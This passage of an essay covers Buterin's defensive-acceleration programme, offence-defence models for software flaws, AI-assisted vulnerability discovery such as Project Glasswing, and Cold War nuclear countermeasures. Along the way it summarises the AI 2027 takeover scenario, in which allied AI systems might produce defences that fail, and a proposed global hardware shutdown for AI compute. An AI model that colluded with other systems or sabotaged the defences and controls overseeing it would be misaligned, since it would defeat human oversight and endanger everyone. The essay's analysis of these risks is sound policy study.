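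Some protective technologies also help attackers. *Trust Everything*, an essay on secure technology, gives the example of a cryptographic protocol that strengthens defence but also lets a group of attackers coordinate unnoticed. Buterin replies that the distinction between protective and dangerous technology, like the concept of freedom, is unclear at the edges but still useful. That is a fair defence when the comparison is between filtering air and engineering viruses. It helps much less with general-purpose technologies, for which Sandberg himself expects the approach to work less well. AI is the most important of these, and Buterin concedes that even research meant to make it safer sometimes makes it more capable.

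Buterin ran into a version of this problem while helping to design *quadratic funding*, a method of distributing grants. In the basic version, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project therefore receives $10,000 if a hundred people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. The formula rewards broad support, but donors can't use it to say that a project does harm. Buterin observes that a completely neutral system would fund both sides of a war. He persuaded one programme to let people pay to reduce a project's grant, but many of them hated the option.

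### Who pays for defence, and who uses it?

Markets tend to underpay for protection because much of the benefit goes to people who didn't buy it. Suppose an air filter costs an office $100 a year, saves the office $40 in sick leave and saves everyone else $200 by slowing the spread of disease. The filter is worth more than twice its price, but the office has no financial reason to install it.

Customers pay for some safety once they notice a danger. The economists Galasso and Luo studied the effect of widely reported accidents with medical radiation devices, which made doctors much more aware of the risk. After the accidents, makers of diagnostic devices applied for many more patents on radiation safety, relative to patents on other improvements such as sharper images. The finding supports the hope that companies will invent protection when buyers demand it. But this demand came only after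 accidents had harmed patients, and protection against an existential catastrophe has to be developed before the first one happens.

Buterin's main answer is to fund defences as public goods. His latest proposal, "deep funding", relies on judging which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. A jury makes a small random sample of these comparisons. Competing AI models estimate the rest, and the final result combines the models in the way that best fits the jury's answers. The jurors compare projects instead of estimating what each is worth to humanity, because people make such estimates poorly. In one well-known study, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds and about the same to save 200,000. Deep funding could direct money to obscure but essential work, but somebody still has to provide the money.

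Paying for an invention is also only part of the cost of protection, as a calculation in Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) shows. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, tests that give immediate results by three, and a modest strengthening of the immune system by 1.5. Together, these measures could cut the spread by a factor of 18. If one person with measles would otherwise infect 15 others, the average would fall to 0.8 and the outbreak would die out.

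The figure depends on almost everyone having all three defences. If each measure covered only half of the occasions on which the disease could spread, the average would be

15 × 0.625 × 0.667 × 0.833 ≈ 5.2

and measles would still spread rapidly. Even with full coverage, a total reduction by a factor of ten, the lower end of Buterin's own range, would leave the average at 1.5. A community of enthusiasts can protect itself to some degree, but it can't stop a pandemic.

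Buterin hopes that legal liability will encourage wider use of existing defences. He suggests that if an AI hijacks equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, the equipment's owners or operators should be liable. Hospitals, laboratories and data centres would then have a reason to buy these defences. Liability gives them less reason to guard against the worst disasters, because no owner could pay for the damage and there might be no court left to hear the case.

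### What if AI arrives first?

Buterin found one criticism of his 2023 essay more compelling than the rest. Critics in AI safety agreed that his defences might work if the world had fifty years to build them. But they thought that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, so people would also have to slow the dangerous technology down. Buterin's historical examples, such as cities that cleaned their air after decades of smog, don't resolve this problem, because a hostile superintelligence might not leave anyone time to respond.

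One of Buterin's replies is that powerful AI would speed up defence too. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes an AI that kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin points out that in the same scenario medicine has already cured cancer and ageing. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by then, the second strongest can install sensors and air filters. Even imperfect defences might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position to lose, if they created a good chance that its attack would partly fail.

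He sets three preconditions. The leading AI must not control the people or machines responsible for security everywhere, must not be able to disable all their defences at once by hacking, and must not have persuaded everybody that defence is unnecessary. The first is especially hard to meet if AI develops the defences. In the scenario, the most capable systems form an alliance, and they could fail to invent whatever would stop them, or produce versions that don't work. Having more AI companies might not help much if they all train their models on similar data with similar methods.

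Buterin also accepts measures that slow AI down. He would begin with liability, mainly for users, but also for the companies that develop an AI or offer it as a service, since many users could never pay for the damage from a major disaster. He prefers this to rules based on today's technology, which can quickly become outdated. California's SB-1047, a failed bill, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.

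If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Manufacturers would put a secure chip in every piece of industrial AI hardware. The hardware would run only if it received new signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the three bodies could not exempt one customer from a shutdown. He values this because he considers armed forces the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects them to demand exemptions from any ordinary law. Consumer laptops would be unaffected.

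The mechanism would have to exist long before anyone needed it. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year, old machines keep running, and all new ones contain the chip from today, a shutdown could remove 90 percent of computing power after four years, but 99 percent only after seven. If critics are right that superintelligence could arrive in six years, a 99 percent shutdown would come too late unless owners also retired or modified their old machines.

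Hardware that needs all three signatures would also concentrate power, because any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. That may be worth accepting to get a brake that nobody can escape, but it is odd in a programme that distrusts central control.

### Is it still acceleration?

Buterin calls both liability and the hardware mechanism temporary stopgaps, because he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years. The pause is meant to give people time to build defences. He suggests that a year of work in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency. If so, a short pause could achieve a great deal, but he offers no evidence for the figure. The pause would also stop most of the AI that he expects to help design vaccines and find software bugs, so defenders would have to do more with the remaining 1 to 10 percent of computing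 power.

By July 2025, Buterin had gone further, writing that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. He also favoured an international treaty on the most advanced hardware. This amounts to slowing the most dangerous technology and speeding up defences, as Bostrom proposed in 2002. Nielsen had already remarked in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that Buterin's position can't be reduced to either "slow down" or "go faster".

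The forecasters Buterin criticised have moved in a similar direction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. The plan would slow research, require more openness from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries. Buterin had already argued for spreading power when he criticised the group's original scenario, in which humanity's survival depends on a single leading AI.

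The only part of accelerationism left in d/acc is the claim, much narrower than Andreessen's, that restraint can only delay danger and lasting safety has to come from better defences. D/acc also requires the world to cooperate on a pause for at least a year or two, although Buterin's main objection to slowing down was that somebody would cheat.

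## Does defence gain on attack as both improve?

Attackers and defenders often use the same tools. A program that finds weaknesses in software helps both the company that wants to fix them and the thief who wants to exploit them, so even under d/acc some advances will also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI built for defence may speed up attack as well. Whether general progress makes people safer therefore depends partly on which side gains more when both improve.

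Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that in several kinds of conflict, extra effort on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

One common definition treats the offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, then $6 million should overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe reply that the ratio can change with the amounts. A wall along half a border gives little protection because an attacker can go round it, so extending it along the whole border far more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line left the Belgian border uncovered, partly because of the cost, and the German plan of 1940 took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

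Their model of a ground invasion works similarly. Suppose an army can cross a border at ten points, each with room for one division, and needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates. With one division on each side, 0.8 of a division gets through. With two on each side, 1.2 get through. With five, the defender has half a division at every point, which is just enough to stop all five attacking divisions.

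### A fixed stock of flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to "zero days", which are flaws in software that its makers and users don't yet know about. Let N be the number of flaws in a program. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random, and the defenders repair every flaw they find. The chance that the defenders have missed a particular flaw is (N − D)/N, so attackers can expect to have

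A × (N − D) ÷ N

usable flaws. Suppose the program has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, only about one flaw will be on both lists, and the attackers have nine left to use. If each side finds 50, the attackers have 25. If each finds 90, they are back to nine, and if each finds all 100, they have none.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla had argued that defenders rarely find the same flaws as attackers, so their searches achieve little. In this model he is right at first, since defenders who find 10 flaws deprive attackers of only one. His argument fails once defenders have found most of the flaws.

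Many attackers need only one flaw. If a system has 100 flaws and defenders have found half of them, attackers have to find two to expect one that still works. They have to find ten if defenders have found 90, and all 100 if defenders have found 99. Defenders therefore have to find nearly all the flaws before a determined attacker has serious difficulty.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce this pattern:

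- A defender who fully protects a weak point can stop attacks there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every weak point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defences can meet it. They think defensive drones might, because drones can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn, but they are far from certain.

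### What can keep attackers ahead

The calculation assumes that nobody adds new flaws. Suppose instead that programmers add 20 a year, and defenders then find and repair half of all the flaws in the program each year. The number left at the end of each year settles at 20. If better tools let defenders find and repair 90 percent, the number falls to about two. But if programmers use similar tools to write ten times as much code, with as many flaws per line, it rises to 22. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect defenders to win in the long run only if they can find a large majority of flaws and do so faster than new ones are added.

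It also assumes that everybody installs the repairs. The table goes back to the fixed stock of 100 flaws and shows how many of them attackers can use when users install 100, 80 or 50 percent of the repairs.

| Flaws found by each side | All repairs installed | 80% installed | 50% installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

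If users install only half of the repairs, defenders never reach the phase in which they gain. Every improvement in the search for flaws leaves attackers with more flaws to exploit, even though the defenders' search improves just as much.

Some organisations do little to defend themselves. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that lag behind in security, points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is relevant only if companies invest in defence. If a company's defenders keep finding and repairing 10 of the 100 flaws while attackers go from finding 10 to finding 90, the number of flaws the attackers can use rises from nine to 81. The same technical progress can therefore make one company safer and another with the same software less safe.

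Automation could help defenders, because automated tools may find the same flaws as one another more often than human experts do. If each side finds 50 of 100 flaws and the two lists are identical, attackers have nothing left once users install the repairs, whereas independent searches would leave them about 25. This overlap is also a reason to give defenders the best tools first. If a stronger AI model can find everything that a weaker one can, defenders who use the stronger model early can in principle repair every flaw that attackers will later find with the weaker one.

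### Early access for defenders

AI developers have now tried to give defenders an advantage. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld it from the public but set up Project Glasswing, which let organisations such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation use the model to secure important software. OpenAI has a similar project called Daybreak.

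Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports the first results. Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and several partners said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model.

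Repairs lagged far behind discovery in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 such projects, and Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of these. About 91 percent were real and 62 percent were serious. If the same share of the rest were serious, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had repaired 75.

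This number is low partly because the count was early, when maintainers still had most of the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic may also have missed some unannounced repairs. But it acknowledges a shortage of people to check reports and write repairs, and some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly. It later decided to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them.

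The same update describes much faster repairs where companies could change their own code. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests repairs, used a weaker public model to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says these repairs were faster largely because the companies didn't have to go through outside volunteers.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) on Schneier on Security, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details. Outside tests give some reason to doubt his first point. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-stage cyberattacks, and the security company XBOW called it a significant step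 up from all existing models on a test involving websites. Neither test measured how many flaws other models would have found in the code Mythos examined, so Schneier's complaint about missing details has some force. Anthropic's reason for withholding them is that publishing a flaw before users have repaired it would help attackers.

### How long is the head start?

Early access protects people only until attackers have comparable tools. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so its release ends the period in which developers can choose who uses that level of ability. In October 2026, Barry estimated this period at six to seven months for computer security in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

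Other measurements suggest a shorter lead. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, though it covers open-weight models older than GLM-5.3. In general ability, rather than computer security, the best open-weight model was only 93 days behind on 3 December, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

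The Glasswing partners had about four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that a model with strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos was now available to everyone. Uren (2026) had argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that developers could no longer confine such abilities to well-meaning users. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, gave a similar warning the same week.

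A lead of several months looks like more than enough time to deal with a single flaw. Anthropic reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average. By convention, the finder then waits about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can update. The whole process takes about two months, or a third of the lead that Epoch AI measured.

The difficulty is that there are many flaws and many people have to act. Anthropic gives no measured time for installation, but a calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose that checking and reporting a flaw takes a month and writing the repair takes two weeks. If defenders have a lead of six and a half months, five months remain for installation. If users install half of the outstanding repairs every two months, about 82 percent will be in place when attackers catch up. If they need five months to install half, the share is 50 percent,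 and the table shows that attackers gain from every improvement at that level. With a lead of only four months, the shares fall to 58 and 29 percent.

The lead also does little for organisations without early access, unless they run software that someone else has repaired. Defenders need a new lead with each generation of models, because a stronger model may find flaws that the previous one missed.

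Publishing a repair reveals that a flaw exists, which can help attackers until users receive the repair. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox after Mozilla had published the repairs but before users received them.

### Finding is technical, fixing is organisational

A post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, explains why repairs lag behind. *One does not simply defend agentically*, by Dave Chismon, starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face only technical problems, while defenders face only political ones.

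In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) sets out Chismon's reasoning. An attacker can tell whether an attack has worked, and automated tools do well when success is clear, but a defender often has no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a defender works on systems that people are using. A repair that cuts off remote access for staff may do as much damage as the attack it was meant to prevent. Chismon writes that some board members would see little difference between the two disasters, except that the board can't confront an attacker. Somebody therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

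Defenders also lose time getting money and permission. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) gives examples such as finding the budget to replace an old server or persuading the people who run a system to interrupt it for repairs. An attacker can devote all of his effort to attacking, while for a business security is one cost among many.

The Glasswing figures fit this argument. Finding flaws became much easier for everyone who had the model, but repairs came quickly where one company owned the code and slowly where outsiders had to ask volunteers for help. Chismon's argument applies less to companies like Mozilla, which can write a repair once and distribute it to all their users. Automatic updates resemble Weinberg's technological fixes because one decision by the supplier replaces millions of decisions by users. They are harder to introduce in a hospital or a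 power station, where an update might stop equipment that people depend on.

Chismon still recommends that defenders use AI, starting with low-risk tasks such as summarising reports of new threats, and judging riskier ones by how far their effects would reach and how easily somebody could reverse them. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes further uses, including making systems harder to attack and detecting threats. The NCSC also plans to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and essential services, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. But Chismon says that nobody has yet worked out how to make such automatic defence safe enough, and that organisations can't wait until somebody does.

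These delays matter for the claim that faster progress makes people safer. If AI developers find flaws twice as fast but organisations keep installing repairs at the old pace, more known flaws will be unrepaired at any given time. This is the situation in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, where dangerous technology speeds up but part of the protection doesn't.

### Have attackers gained so far?

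The evidence from 2026 is mixed. NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* told organisations to expect many software patches, because AI was exposing technical problems that had built up over decades. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but according to Martin, nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks by late September.

Then, in what some people called "Black October", a rush of announcements revealed critical flaws in widely used software. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April. He expected more incidents, but not a new kind of disaster. After October, he largely stood by this view but admitted he was nervous about it and no longer thought "fine" was the right word. He noted that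 finding a flaw is only one step in a successful attack. He also thought reports of overworked emergency teams might be a sign that the system was working.

The number of announced flaws can't show whether defence is gaining on attack, because it rises when defenders search better, which they must do before they can catch up with attackers. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the important number is how many unrepaired flaws attackers have found, which they don't publish.

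*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is very useful to ask which side the balance favours, because "balance" can refer to how much damage attacks do, how difficult they are or whether countries feel tempted to start them, and because governments should try to shift it towards defence whatever the answer. This is sensible advice for choosing security measures. But anyone who recommends speeding up all technology needs to know which side will gain, because they are not choosing measures that favour defence.

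### How far does software resemble other dangers?

Even if defenders eventually win in software, they may not in other fields. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that some abilities may favour attackers however large the defenders' lead. For example, even a very good AI model of proteins might not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker model.

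That paper adds that the nature of the field matters most when technology approaches the limit of what it can do, because a lead in ability then gives little advantage. The limit favours defenders in a program with a finite number of flaws, since they can remove every flaw, but it favours attackers in a field where no defence works well.

Several features make software unusually favourable to defenders:

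| Feature that helps defenders | Software | Biology | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can remove the weakness itself | Usually, by changing the code | Only partly, for example by vaccinating people | No, because buildings and bodies can't withstand a direct hit |
| They can copy protection cheaply | Yes, almost without cost | A design is cheap to copy, but somebody has to make and deliver every dose | No, each shelter or interceptor costs money |
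| They can test protection quickly and safely | Often, on a copy of the system | Slowly, because human trials take time | Only in part, since nobody can rehearse a nuclear war |
| They can survive a failure and learn from it | Usually | Not always, because a pathogen can spread | One failure can destroy a city |

Openness also often helps defenders of software. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing a program's code helps its defenders more than it helps hackers. Software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway, and programmers who learn of one can fix it. An army gains little from publishing a map of its minefields, because outsiders have little to teach it and it can't easily redesign its defences whenever somebody finds a gap.

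Biology shares some of these features, since laboratories can copy a vaccine design that researchers elsewhere have published. But people still have to be vaccinated, and getting protection to everyone, which already causes trouble in software, is the slow part of the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study which suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biology.

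Nuclear weapons differ most. A bank can lose money to a hundred intrusions and improve its security after each, but a country can't learn to stop warheads this way, because each one that gets through can destroy a city. Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern includes a period in which attackers gain, so it is reassuring only for people who can survive that period.

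## What did technical countermeasures do to nuclear risk?

The atomic bomb began as a countermeasure. In 1939, physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build one first, and Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that such a weapon was possible. The United States, with British help, set up the Manhattan Project to build the bomb before Germany did. Its scientists reasoned, much as Aschenbrenner does about superintelligence, that an enemy would build the weapon anyway and should not have it first.

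### The race against Germany

Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) conclude in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* that German scientists never started a programme to build an atomic bomb. The scientists studied nuclear energy on a wartime budget of about 10 million marks, while the Manhattan Project cost $2 billion. Popp and colleagues estimate that a mark was about as large a burden on the German economy as a dollar was on the American, so the American effort was some 200 times as large.

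A uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means. A few plutonium bombs might have been possible if a determined programme had begun by about mid-1940. In spring 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum in a few days explaining how a bomb could work. Nobody in Germany produced anything like it, so German officials had no scientific basis for spending a fortune on a bomb.

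Outsiders could guess some of this at the time. German physicists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, which suggested that they had time to spare. Peierls read those from the first few years and saw no sign of a crash programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British scientists learned in the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but the Americans did not believe them. That August, the committee overseeing the Manhattan Project still thought that Germany might have a usable bomb first if the war dragged on. In March 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, noticed that the scientists behind a new German paper seemed not to know a decisive point, but he warned that they might be feigning ignorance.

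The fear ended in November 1944, eight months before the first American atomic test, when an American intelligence team called the Alsos Mission captured German papers in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, calling the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons.

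The work went on, partly because so many people had committed so much to it. The workforce had peaked at about 125,000 that summer. James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". Planners had also considered targets outside Germany long before. Makhijani (1995), in *“Always” the target?*, cites minutes from May 1943 in which they named the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, as the best first target, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode.

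Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because his reason for being there no longer applied. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that General Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project, said over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat's colleagues most often told him they stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers.

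The people who started the project in 1942 had good reason to be afraid, and no prudent officer would have relied on a few journal articles. Their mistake came later, when the premise that a rival would build a bomb anyway had collapsed and nobody in authority treated this as a reason to stop. A defender of the project can answer that some country would have built the bomb eventually, but the project, begun to counter a German bomb that did not exist, brought the Soviet one forward. The Soviet Union built its first bomb in 1949 with the help of designs stolen from Los Alamos by Klaus Fuchs, who had earlier helped Peierls survey the German papers.

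### Submarines that made a first strike pointless

Once both superpowers had the bomb, each felt pressure to strike before a surprise attack destroyed its own bombers and missiles. Missile submarines, which the US Navy first sent on patrol in 1960, removed much of this pressure. An attacker who could not find the submarines at sea would face retaliation even if the rest of the attack succeeded.

Soviet planners also applied the idea on land. In the late 1960s, a high-level commission recommended absorbing an attack before retaliating, which required missiles in hardened silos (Podvig 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). Such a force can retaliate even if part of it is destroyed. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

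The twelve submarines that the United States is building to replace its present fleet will cost well over $100 billion. Submarines are also dangerous to operate. Podvig counts 25 nuclear weapons that went down with three Soviet submarines. In 1977, a mistake while loading a missile in Kamchatka damaged its fuel tanks, and the missile caught fire and exploded. The warhead landed in the water undamaged.

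None of this required a treaty, because each side could protect its own forces without the other's consent. But the safety depended on navies keeping submarines at sea and on leaders trusting those submarines enough to wait before launching.

### Locks on warheads

Permissive action links are coded locks meant to prevent a different danger, the use of a weapon without authority. In 1960, members of Congress who toured NATO bases found allied aircraft armed with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single American sentry. Two years later, President Kennedy ordered the locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could arm them without a code from higher command. The locks come close to Weinberg's idea of a technological fix, because they work regardless of what the officer holding the weapon believes.

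Code locks to prevent unauthorised use cost little compared with the nuclear weapons themselves, but commanders worried that a code might not arrive in a war. For that reason, American missile submarines, which were a safeguard against surprise attack, went without such locks throughout the Cold War.

A lock's protection also depends on how people handle its code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until the 1970s. The Air Force denies this.

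For a long time the Soviet Union relied on procedure rather than locks. Podvig writes that its weapons received locks much later, but that a separate organisation stored most warheads away from the missiles and aircraft. Once missiles were kept ready with warheads attached, designers made the system physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leadership had sent a preliminary command. They wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Neither separate storage nor the preliminary command protects against a leader who deliberately orders a launch.

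### Counting missiles from orbit

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The CORONA satellites, which dropped capsules of exposed film from orbit, helped show by 1961 that the United States was ahead. Without such pictures, each side would have had to arm itself against the largest force the other might be hiding.

Satellites then made treaties possible between governments that would not let inspectors in. In the agreements of 1972, the two superpowers promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and not to hide missiles from them deliberately, so verification depended on a political promise as well as on technology. The technology required more than a hundred CORONA launches over twelve years. A less obvious drawback was that the photographs analysts used to count silos could also help targeting officers locate them.

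Satellites could count silos and submarines but could not see how many warheads a missile carried. The 1972 agreements limited what satellites could count.

### Shields and multiple warheads

Both superpowers were by then developing missiles to shoot down other missiles. The cheapest way for an attacker to overcome this defense was to put several separately aimed warheads on each missile, so that the defender would run out of interceptors first. The United States deployed its first missile with separately aimed warheads in 1970. Its number of strategic warheads more than doubled during the decade, although its number of missiles hardly changed.

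Multiple warheads also made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys 50 silos and has no missiles left, while the victim still has 50. If every missile carries ten, the attacker destroys all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keeps 80. In Podvig's account, Soviet planners also saw a defensive use for multiple warheads, because the few missiles that survived an attack could hit more targets in retaliation.

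Shields are ambiguous for a similar reason. A shield that can stop 100 warheads achieves little against an attack with 1,000. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 of a rival's 1,000 warheads on the ground, the shield might stop the remaining 100. The rival may therefore see the shield as preparation for an attack, whatever its owner intends.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 removed one motive for adding warheads by restricting missile defences. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The United States closed its only site in 1976, after a few months of operation. But the treaty did not limit missiles with multiple warheads, and both sides kept deploying them.

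### Alarms

Early-warning radars and satellites were meant to rule out a surprise attack. By the 1970s, American satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' notice of a missile attack from the Soviet Union, enough for bombers to take off and for a president to decide how to respond. The warning systems also created a new risk of false alarms, caused by computer faults or operator mistakes.

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, a White House military aide, and mistakenly reported that a missile had been launched from a submarine off Oregon. Odom wonders how to use "the remaining four or five minutes" in declassified records published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, in *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

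On 9 November, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live displays at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, which then showed 1,400 incoming missiles. According to National Security Archive records, NORAD concluded eight minutes later that an attack was under way. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the precise failure. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, noted that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

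On 3 June 1980, a computer began inserting the digit 2 into routine messages that should have reported zero missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. A White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that almost the same thing happened three days later. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, though Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that tests could not make the suspect circuit fail again.

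The best-known detail comes from a memoir by the former official Robert Gates. He describes a night when Odom woke Carter's adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski to report 2,200 incoming missiles, then called back with the correction a minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president. Historians still disagree about the date. The National Security Archive placed the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980.

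Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less confident because a false alarm during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis might have escalated. Odom doubted a new option in the American war plan, which was to launch missiles while an attack was still on its way. He argued in a memo, later published by the National Security Archive, that the warning systems were "just not good enough".

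In the most famous alarm, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported several missiles from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. A mistake was especially dangerous that year because senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike, as documents from the National Security Archive (2018) confirm. Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war.

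Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". The software had misread sunlight conditions, the alarm went up the chain of command automatically, and other officers would probably have recognised it as false. If they had believed it, the most serious step they would have taken was to issue the preliminary command, after which the General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. People had also distrusted their equipment in earlier cases. When a fault in the mid-1970s sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on alert, only one division obeyed.

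Part of the protection came from everybody knowing that the warning equipment was bad. Better equipment would help less than one might expect. Suppose a surprise attack has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year and there are five false alarms a year. An alarm then has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being real. If engineers reduce false alarms to one every ten years, the chance is still only about 1 percent, but operators may have grown used to trusting the system. The alarms were survivable because it was possible to wait, thanks to silos, submarines and a policy of not rushing to use them. Podvig thinks this policy was perhaps the most important safeguard.

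It may be weakening. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has mentioned the option of using nuclear weapons in response to reliable data that missiles are on their way, although Podvig suspects this may be meant mainly to keep an attacker uncertain.

### Golden Dome and the end of the treaties

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a far larger defence, now called Golden Dome, which is to include interceptors in orbit. In May he put the cost at $175 billion. *Золотые купола* (Kornev and Leonova, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, reports that the Congressional Budget Office has estimated the cost at $1.2 to 3.6 trillion, roughly seven to twenty times Trump's figure.

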